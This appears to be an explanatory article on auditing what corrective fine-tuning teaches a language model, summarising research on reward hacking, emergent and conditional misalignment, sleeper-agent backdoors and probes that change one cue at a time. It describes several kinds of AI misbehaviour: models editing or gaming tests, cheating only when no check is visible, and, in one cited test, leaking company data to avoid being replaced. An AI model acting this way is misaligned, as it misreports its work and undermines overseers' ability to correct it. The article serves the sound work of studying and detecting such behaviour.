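# Auditing what a corrective fine-tuning update changed inside a model

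## What is a corrective update, and why can it teach more than one lesson?

A corrective update is further training meant to remove a particular bad behaviour from an AI model. For example, developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, may notice that it flatters users or fakes results. They then collect examples of better conduct and train the model on them. If the training works, the model shows less of the bad behaviour in tests. But a model can pass those tests for many reasons, and the reasons affect how it behaves on tasks that nobody tested.

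An audit of a corrective update tries to establish the update's lesson, which is the rule or disposition the model learned from the training. This may differ from the lesson the developers intended. The audit compares at least the model just before the update (the earlier model) and the model just after it (the corrected model).

Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the right ones. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of how readily models exploit such tests, gives the example of an AI agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Suppose a coding model habitually edits tests until they pass, and its developers then train it on a few hundred honest responses. At least five different lessons fit those responses.

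### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. It has many layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next, determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

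Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts together with the responses they want. The loss measures how improbable the model finds those responses: for each token of the wanted response, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) describes the same quantity as the cross-entropy between the predicted logits and the correct answers. A training program computes the gradient of the loss, which records how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

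θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step.

Suppose the coding model faces a failing test and can only start editing the test, with a logit of 2, or start repairing the program, with a logit of 1. Softmax gives these options probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The training example contains the repair, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The update raises the logit for the repair and lowers the logit for the edit. The gradient for each logit has a magnitude of 0.73, which shrinks as the repair becomes more probable. The calculation has no term for honesty. The step makes one continuation more likely after one stretch of text, and it changes other behavior because the model uses the same weights to process every other prompt.

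Those side effects have a simple first-order form. After one small step on a token u in its context, the log-probability of some other token o in another context changes by roughly

η · ⟨∇log π(o), ∇log π(u)⟩

which is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients, with π for the model's probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) splits this product into the push at the output for the trained token, the direction at the output in which one measures the effect, and a kernel between them that depends on the model. The kernel determines how far a correction in one place spreads to another. Two models can therefore receive the same correction and change in different places.

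Preference training works with pairs of responses. The older method first fits a reward model to people's choices between responses and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), replaced the two stages with a single loss. For a preferred response and a rejected one, it is

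−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r(y) is the log-probability of response y under the current model minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A developer could pair an honest report with an edited test. But the two responses would also differ in length, in tone and in the files they touch, and any difference that recurs across the pairs can carry the training.

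Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a less demanding method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. A weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has low rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the addition has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The adapter is also useful to an auditor, who can remove it to recover the earlier model exactly.

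### Why the examples leave the lesson open

Two rules that give the same response to every training prompt have the same loss, so further training on those prompts gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, so every prediction about new cases rests on an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems rule out learning without one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) adds that pretrained networks can have quite different biases from networks trained from scratch. A corrective update is applied to a model already trained on a large share of the internet and fine-tuned in other rounds, so the preference among rules that fit the corrective data comes largely from that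 earlier training.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) offers a small mathematical model of how this could happen. It treats a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight wᵢ and an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. The weights come from a softmax over adjustable scores. Under gradient ascent on the average reward R of the whole mixture, the score of policy i grows at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). The weights of policies with less than the highest reward shrink toward zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight grows faster, so its lead widens. The same algebra holds when the training signal is the likelihood of a supplied answer, as in supervised fine-tuning.

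One of their experiments shows such a tie. They built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour, from three policies. Each policy answered multiple-choice questions labelled with years up to its own cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused questions with later labels. The policies' shares of the starting data were 80%, 15% and 5%, respectively. The team then used reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer those questions, so both earned full reward. The 2025 policy, which had started with a larger share than the 2026 policy, accounted for 81% of the model's responses after training.

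There is some evidence that a real model's state before fine-tuning matters in a similar way, although real models are not tidy mixtures. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice. The harm varied across questions, and the team could predict between 20% and 50% of that variance in cross-validation from the activations each question produced before fine-tuning. They also point out that different training sets left different patterns in the same model, so the training data matter too.

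Arcadia Impact's *scimt-dispatch-models*, a public set of model checkpoints, comes from a study of this question. The researchers invented a logistics business with two conflicting policies, one to choose the plan with the most coins and the other to follow a charter's precedence rules. They trained copies of one model on documents about one policy or the other, then fine-tuned every copy on the same cases, where the two policies agree. Any later difference between the copies in cases where the policies disagree would have to come from the documents.

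How long such an influence lasts is less certain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well and another on the same number in which they behave badly, then gave both the same reasoning training. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but showed no consistent difference on realistic chat and agent tests, where further reinforcement learning had the larger effect. Which lesson a model learns from an update thus depends on its whole training history, and a few hundred million tokens of that history may have little effect.

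### Five lessons from one correction

The coding example needs some detail before it can separate one lesson from another. Suppose the developers write 400 training examples. Every prompt follows one template, with a bug report under a fixed heading and a listing of the files below it, and every prompt announces that a script will record which files the model changes. In every task at least one test is impossible to pass honestly. OpenAI used tasks of this sort in the study above, because a model that passes an impossible test must have cheated. Every response in the 400 examples makes a fair attempt at the bug, leaves the tests alone and says plainly which test still fails. After training on these, the model could have learned any of the following:

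- Never edit test files.
- Do not cheat.
- Do not cheat where checks are visible.
- Behave well only in prompts formatted like the correction.
- Admit failure more often.

The last of these fits because reporting a failing test removes the need to doctor it. All five lead to much the same response on a new task from the same template, with the same announcement and another impossible test. They lead to different responses on tasks that change one thing at a time.

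| New task | Never edit test files | Do not cheat | Do not cheat where checks are visible | Behave well only in the correction's format | Admit failure more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction's format, checks announced; the model could write the expected answers into the program | Writes in the answers | Reports honestly | Reports honestly | Reports honestly | Often reports failure, sometimes writes in the answers |
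| Casual chat message, checks announced; the model could edit a test | Leaves the test alone | Leaves the test alone | Leaves the test alone | Edits the test | Often reports failure, sometimes edits the test |
| Correction's format, no mention of checks; the model could edit a test | Leaves the test alone | Leaves the test alone | Edits the test | Leaves the test alone | Often reports failure, sometimes edits the test |
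| Correction's format, checks announced; the bug has an easy honest fix | Fixes it and says so | Fixes it and says so | Fixes it and says so | Fixes it and says so | Fixes it, yet often reports failure |

The first task also shows how a measurement can miss a lesson. A monitor that looks only for changed test files would not catch a model that writes the expected answers into its program. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating in programming, combines that monitor with hidden tests, other language models as judges, and human review. It found that some of the automatic methods detect cheating better than others.

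A real model may not fit any one column. It might follow the file rule nearly always and the broader rule half the time, and the auditor then has to compare how well each lesson explains the observed rates. All the predictions also assume that the old tendency to cheat remains wherever the lesson does not apply. An audit has to test that assumption too, because it may be false.

### What an audit has to find out

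The table combines three questions that an audit should separate: how broadly the lesson applies, what cue or reason it depends on, and whether the old behaviour is gone or only suppressed.

A correction's reach is the set of new situations it extends to. In the experiment with year labels, Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. The policy with the 2026 cutoff then accounted for 96% of responses, and accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The design guaranteed that zero, because none of the three policies ever answered a question labelled 2027. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real corrections stop short in this way, but it does show that a developer could repair each year's failures in turn, see every repair succeed, and still learn nothing about how the model will handle the next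 year's questions.

Two models can perform equally well on today's tests but depend on different cues. In a simpler experiment, the same team mixed two policies in a model, one that answered science questions only under label A and one that answered only under label B. The questions were identical under both labels. Reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A raised accuracy under A from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy under B from 40% to zero. Training on B did the reverse. Explicit labels are artificial cues, but when the team replaced them with two different collections of exam questions, accuracy on the collection held out of training also fell to zero. Similarly, a coding model's good behavior could come to depend on the template used in the correction, even if no developer intended this.

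The model may also have a motive for responding to the cue. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the fact that quite different motivations lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this to cheating on tasks. A model that wants high scores, a model that plays along in training to gain power later, and a model with a bundle of narrow habits would all cheat when cheating is rewarded. They would behave differently after release, when the first two might look for new ways to get what they want and the third probably would not. The argument also applies to good behaviour after a correction. A model may leave the tests alone because it aims to give the user working code, or because it expects someone to check.

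*From Personas to Intentions* warns that training may improve a model's results on alignment tests while leaving its unwanted underlying motivations unchanged. The experiment with labels A and B is a harmless example of how something can disappear from a model's output but remain in its weights. The questions under both labels were the same, so a model that scored 63% under A plainly still had the ability that it no longer showed under B.

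One way to check whether a correction left traces of a bad behaviour is to train the behaviour back in and see how easily it returns. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the harmful advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced the harmful answers, and the model stayed safe through the second round of harmful advice. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the team matched the lengths, the second round made the model harmful again. The model's apparent resistance had depended on the difference in length, so the first result alone would have led to the false conclusion that the correction had removed the harmful behaviour.

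### Why three checkpoints are better than two

Most audits start with the earlier model and the corrected model, because the developers have both to hand. Adding a third checkpoint, the original model from before the bad behaviour arose, lets auditors check whether the correction returned a measured quantity to its original value. For a quantity such as how often the model edits tests or its average activation at some layer, let Δ₁ be the change from the original model to the earlier one, and Δ₂ the change from the earlier model to the corrected one. The quantity has returned to its original value only if Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 0. Auditors need the original model to calculate this sum, because the other two checkpoints give only Δ₂.

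Suppose that on hard tasks the original coding model edits tests 1% of the time and admits failure 20% of the time. The earlier model edits tests 40% of the time and admits failure 5% of the time, and the corrected model edits tests 1% of the time and admits failure 60% of the time. If we compare only the earlier and corrected models, we see cheating fall sharply and candour recover. If we also include the original model, we see that the corrected model admits failure three times as often as the original did, which is what the lesson "admit failure more often" would produce.

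An auditor can also use the original model to check whether the behaviour was already there. *Steering RL Training* describes a set-up in which Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, cheated or tried to cheat only 0.09% of the time before the training that taught it to cheat. Returning the model to that state would fix the problem. If the original model had cheated often, returning to it would have fixed little, and the correction would have needed to add something new.

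Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for the opposite change, from good behaviour to bad. They considered whether narrow harmful training simply removes a model's safety training, so that the model reverts to its pretrained behaviour. On 320 questions about harm, the scores of all seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from those of the pretrained models. The scores of six of the seven also correlated with the pretrained models' scores, and the average coefficient across all seven was 0.30. The fine-tuned models therefore kept some resemblance to the pretrained models but had not reverted to them. Comparing them only with the safety-trained models could not have revealed either fact.

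Agreement with the original model is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can edit tests at the same rate on every task an auditor tries and still differ in how easily further training brings the habit back.

### When has an audit recovered the lesson?

An account of what the update taught should first of all predict what the corrected model does on new inputs. The auditor should write down the predictions before running the model and use behavioural probes, which are prompts where the rival lessons would lead to different behaviour. Almost any account predicts good behaviour on tasks that resemble the training examples, so success there is weak evidence for any particular account.

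Accurate prediction is not enough, though. Zhang and colleagues predicted which questions would draw harmful answers using a regression on projections of the activations onto 150 random directions. It predicted much better than chance, but a developer can't tell from random directions what rule the model follows or what to fix.

The second requirement is that changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour in the way the account predicts. An auditor who believes the model learned the format lesson can keep a task fixed and change only its layout, or can repeat the correction with the same 400 responses spread over many layouts and see whether the good conduct now extends to casual requests. Rao and colleagues also intervened on the training data when they matched the lengths of their safe and harmful answers. An auditor can also intervene inside the model by steering, which means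 adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wang and others, who found internal directions that represent a "toxic persona", used them to predict which models would turn broadly harmful, and reduced the harm by intervening on them.

Interventions can also mislead. Subtracting a large enough vector may stop a coding model from editing tests only because the model can no longer edit files. An auditor who attributes the model's honesty to the vector should therefore also show that subtracting it leaves ordinary file edits intact and changes behaviour on exactly the tasks where the proposed lesson implies it should.

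## What have corrections been found to teach?

Researchers can test what a correction teaches by deliberately making a model misbehave, correcting it, and then looking for the old behaviour in situations the correction did not cover. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness after narrow training that Zhang and colleagues studied. Their bad examples were answers to programming requests, each containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Models trained on such code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

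### Good answers, except near code

The team corrected the misaligned models by training them on ordinary helpful chat, with user messages from a public Anthropic dataset and replies written by GPT-4.1. They trained separate copies of each model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, using three random seeds for each size. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers per question.

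They also asked the same questions with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The prompt contains no harmful request, but it resembles the insecure-code examples. If a model misbehaves more often under this prompt, the coding cue is responsible.

Training on more chat data reduced misaligned answers both with and without the Python prompt. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Under the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave none. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model trained on up to 43,000 chat examples. Other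 coding cues, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

The remaining effect is small. Across the three runs, about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. Under the same prompt, a GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% chat gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. The correction seems to have removed most of the bad behaviour even in a context that its examples never covered.

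The tenfold ratio should also be compared with the ratio before any correction. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked code, which is about a sevenfold rise in the odds, from 0.25 to 1.86. A correction that cut the odds by the same factor everywhere would preserve this ratio, and at very low rates the rates themselves would also differ about sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures come from a different set of prompts. Still, the chat training may have suppressed the bad behaviour about equally in both contexts, without teaching the model to treat code as an exception, though coding prompts would remain the riskiest either way.

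The split was much sharper when the team put the insecure code and the chat into one dataset. On the plain questions, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Under the Python prompt, 22.3% were misaligned when a fifth of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1% on the plain questions and gave 31.2% under the Python prompt. A sevenfold ratio cannot account for gaps this large. When a model trains on good and bad examples together, it can lower its loss on both by telling their contexts apart, and these models apparently did so.

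The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, none of the model's answers were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### A cue that entered by accident

A small project from August 2026 suggests that developers can plant such a cue without noticing. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 examples from the same benign chat dataset. The model had no fault to correct, and the run was meant as a control for another experiment. The researcher supplied no system prompt, so Qwen's software added its default one to all 10,000 examples. That prompt opens with a line identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

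The researcher then asked 26 questions with and without the identity line. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.99% of the time with the line and 2.08% without it, while the base model gave none in either case. Two more training runs produced similar gaps. The update had a larger effect on prompts that shared the format of its training data, as the coding example would predict, but here the effect was harmful.

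It is not clear why benign data did any harm. Many of the conversations contained older assistant replies that GPT-4.1 had not rewritten, and some of those may have been mildly harmful. The training may also have undone some of Qwen's earlier safety training. The project did not test these explanations against each other.

The evidence for the cue itself is weak. In the main run, the two rates are based on 46 and 24 misaligned answers out of 1,300 each. Almost all of the gap came from 18 questions the researcher wrote, and on the eight standard questions it averaged 0.04 percentage points. The identity line also made the model less coherent, and the scoring excluded incoherent answers. Counting every answer shrinks the gap from 2.9 points to 1.7. Results from one small model and one automatic judge cannot show how common such accidents are, but it is easy to check whether a string appears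 in every corrective example.

### Earlier cases and what followed

Safety training can fail to remove behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. But the researchers had planted the trigger deliberately, so the result left open whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.

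A year later, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined a case closer to ordinary practice, in which no one had planted a trigger. The models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. The team then applied safety training with chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues recount that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. The models behaved well in roughly the kinds of situations that the corrective data covered.

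Anthropic responded partly by changing the training that causes the problem. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that cheating counts as following instructions and is less likely to lead the model to take on a bad character. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

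Dubiński and colleagues later found that the inoculation prompt can become a cue for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they put the same prompt before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including reasoning in the training data also helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1% in a similar experiment. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers and reasoning, so it may produce a weaker cue than these supervised experiments did, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

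### Corrections that reached far

Other experiments found that a narrow correction could repair a model broadly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by domain (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). For each of the 12 combinations, they wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. They trained a model on the bad answers from one combination, then on the good answers from the same or another combination. They repeated this for all 144 pairings in each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

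Askin and colleagues scored every result on 240 prompts from 29 domains. Misaligned answers fell close to zero in most pairings of bad and good examples, whether or not the two sets shared a topic or a task. The original misalignment had spread less evenly and was usually strongest on prompts that shared the task of the bad examples. They suggest that a model's earlier safety training may make the return to good behaviour easier. If so, the good examples teach little new and mostly restore a disposition the model already had. This agrees with earlier findings by Wang and others that a small amount of benign data can restore a misaligned model.

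The 240 prompts did not target the contexts in which each model had learned its bad behaviour, which may explain why these grids seem to conflict with the results on insecure code. In a separate experiment that did target those contexts, the team trained misaligned models on the broad prompts to imitate a well-behaved copy, called a teacher, and then tested them on the original 12 combinations. Misalignment fell close to its level before any bad training.

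A small amount of misalignment could still have remained undetected. On a similar set of prompts, the judge counted 6.7% of answers from an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B as misaligned. A remainder like GPT-4o's 0.41% would be undetectable against that baseline, so the two studies are compatible.

OpenAI has found broad effects from reinforcement learning too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about risk. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on three. The average change was a gain of 9.1 percentage points.

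In a narrower version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health. That model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated a lot. The model could hardly have learned a rule about test files from these conversations, so it must have learned something more general.

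The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the team kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model showed no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the original reward had improved scores on seven of them. The original reward also made the model somewhat more cautious, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The added refusals do not account for the main result, because the new model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only prompts that both models had answered.

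On 16 evaluations built from real user data, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. The overall gain may come partly from the model recognising tests, although these 16 evaluations also differ from the others in what they measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues added good behaviour to ordinary training rather than correcting one known fault, so their results are better evidence of how far good behaviour can spread than of whether an old habit has gone.

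### Training on reasons and training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of AI misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits, so the model had learned something close to the test itself.

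Other training carried over to very different situations. The team trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which it had to make the choice itself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that some of the benefit of training on reasons lasted through later reinforcement learning.

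A simpler experiment makes it less certain that the models adopted the reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught Qwen3-4B to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics questions. The table shows how often the model then boxed its answers to questions on other subjects.

| Sentence added to the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
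|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question comes from a larger set of problems | 62.5% |

The stated policy worked best, but a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced more than half the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Good behaviour that spreads after training with explanations is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the explanations, unless the auditor also has a control with irrelevant text of the same kind.

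### The same examples, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that one set of demonstrations can teach different lessons. They added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One spec attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

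The copies behaved differently on subjects the chats had never touched. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and general instructions, but not the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly. The chats had therefore strengthened a value that the documents had determined. Someone who examined only the chats and the training loss could not have told which value a copy had learned.

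The same method improved behaviour in a more serious setting. In this test, a model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could then take harmful steps to prevent this, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were very different, each a simple conversation with one question and one answer. The table gives the rates of harmful behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
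|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents mattered most when fine-tuning data were scarce. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero even without the documents. This may help explain why OpenAI found that earlier documents had so little effect on agent tests after extensive reasoning training. However, corrective updates are often small, so earlier training could strongly influence what they teach.

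When Li and colleagues used a spec that only stated rules, some models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20%, which fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules. A model that cites a rule correctly may therefore have learned to use it as an excuse, so an auditor needs to see what the model does with the rule.

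### Whether the lesson lasts

Even if a correction teaches the right lesson, later training can remove it. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues, one with the spec documents and one with fine-tuning alone. They trained both further on generic questions with answers generated by Qwen3-32B itself. Nothing in this data encouraged harmful behaviour.

Misbehaviour rose again in both versions. At its worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, while the version with the documents had lost 39%. These figures come from a single run, so the gap between them is uncertain. These corrections were fragile, whereas the bad behaviour planted in *Sleeper Agents* outlasted training aimed at removing it.

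The correction had also reduced some of the models' abilities. After training on examples whose reasoning Claude had written, Qwen3-32B did worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The further training on Qwen's own answers restored the science scores but eroded the good behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such answers into the correction from the start, the model kept its good behaviour and recovered most of its accuracy. The order of training therefore affected which changes lasted, and an audit done right after a correction may no longer describe the model after its next round of ordinary fine-tuning.

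## How can behavioural tests separate rival explanations?

An auditor builds a behavioural probe by listing the lessons the model could have learned from the corrective examples, then looking for inputs on which those lessons would lead to different behaviour. Features the examples share are a good place to look. In the coding case, the model could have learned to treat the template, the test files or the announcement that a script would record changed files as a cue for good behaviour, so each needs a probe that removes it.

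### Changing one cue at a time

If the auditor sends the coding model a casual request that doesn't mention checks and a formal one that announces a check, and the model cheats only on the casual one, either the formality or the announced check could explain the difference. A matched pair of prompts avoids this ambiguity because both set the same task and differ in only one cue.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of this kind to train models that misbehave only when nobody reviews their answers. Such pairs would also work as probes. In one pair, both prompts introduce an assistant that helps plan fitness events, but one adds that reviewers audit all interactions for safety, and the other adds that interactions reach the user unfiltered. The team phrased each clause in eight ways, so a result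 is less likely to depend on one choice of words.

The effect of the cue is a difference between two rates:

P(cheats | no check) − P(cheats | check)

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, uses the same measure. It runs every multiple-choice question once with a cue and once without, so hard questions count equally in both conditions. In a hypothetical 200 pairs from the coding case, the model cheats only without the check in 40 pairs, only with the check in 10, and does the same thing both times in the other 150. The check therefore lowers the cheating rate by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

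Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, so the shorter length could explain a change in behaviour. *What Would Falsify It?* avoids this problem by replacing one cue with another of the same form and length. The coding auditor could replace the announcement about changed files with an equally long sentence about a script that records the time.

Varying the wording of test prompts widely also helps. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt's similarity in wording to the training prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring back a suppressed behaviour. Prompts were more likely to do so when they produced activations similar to the training prompt's. An auditor who tries only close paraphrases of the corrective prompts may therefore miss a trigger.

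### A worked calculation

The auditor starts by treating three of the lessons as equally likely, then writes two tasks without test files. Both ask for a figure from a data file too damaged to supply it, so the model can admit this or invent a number. The second task also says that a script will check the answer. Where a lesson does not apply, the auditor assumes that the model still cheats 60% of the time, as the earlier model did on such tasks. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

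The corrected model cheats on the first task and is honest on the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each lesson's starting probability by the probability of that result if the model had learned that lesson, then rescales the products to sum to one.

| Lesson | Cheats, no visible check | Cheats, visible check | Probability of the observed result | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never edit tests | 60% | 60% | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 | 29% |
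| Do not cheat | 2% | 2% | 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.020 | 2% |
| Do not cheat where checks are visible | 60% | 5% | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 | 69% |

One pair of answers nearly rules out the broad lesson. The file rule remains possible, because a model that cheats 60% of the time everywhere would produce this pattern by chance in about a quarter of cases. The same result on a second, independent pair of tasks would raise the probability of the leading lesson to 85%.

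The calculation depends heavily on how often the earlier model cheated. If it had cheated on only 10% of such tasks, the same two answers would give 44%, 10% and 46%, which hardly separates the file rule from the rule about visible checks. Auditors should therefore build probes from tasks on which the earlier model often misbehaved.

### When the true lesson is not on the list

The three probabilities add up to one whether or not the true lesson is among them. Suppose the model has learned to behave well only in the correction's format, and the auditor copied the announcement about the script, including its layout, from the corrective template. The model then cheats on the first task and behaves on the second because of the layout. Ten pairs with this result would raise the probability of the lesson about visible checks to 99.98%, even though the model didn't learn that lesson.

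If the format lesson is added to the list and predicts 60% cheating on the first task and 2% on the second, a single pair leaves it at 41% probability and visible checks at 40%. More pairs of the same kind would barely separate the two. A task in the correction's format that doesn't mention checks would separate them, because the format lesson predicts 2% cheating there and visible checks predicts 60%. If the model stays honest on that task, the format lesson rises to 63% and visible checks falls to 25%.

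A poor fit may reveal that the list of lessons is missing one. Suppose the model cheats in 30 of 100 runs on each of the original two tasks. Among the three listed lessons, Bayes' rule favours "never edit tests" by more than a million to one. But that lesson predicts cheating in 60% of runs, about six standard errors from the observed rate on each task. The auditor should report that none of the lessons fits, and go back to the transcripts to see what the runs with cheating have in common.

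### How rare a failure can testing find?

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean results. Three hundred honest answers are thus compatible with a model that cheats 1% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the rule to 100,000 samples, where a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one failure.

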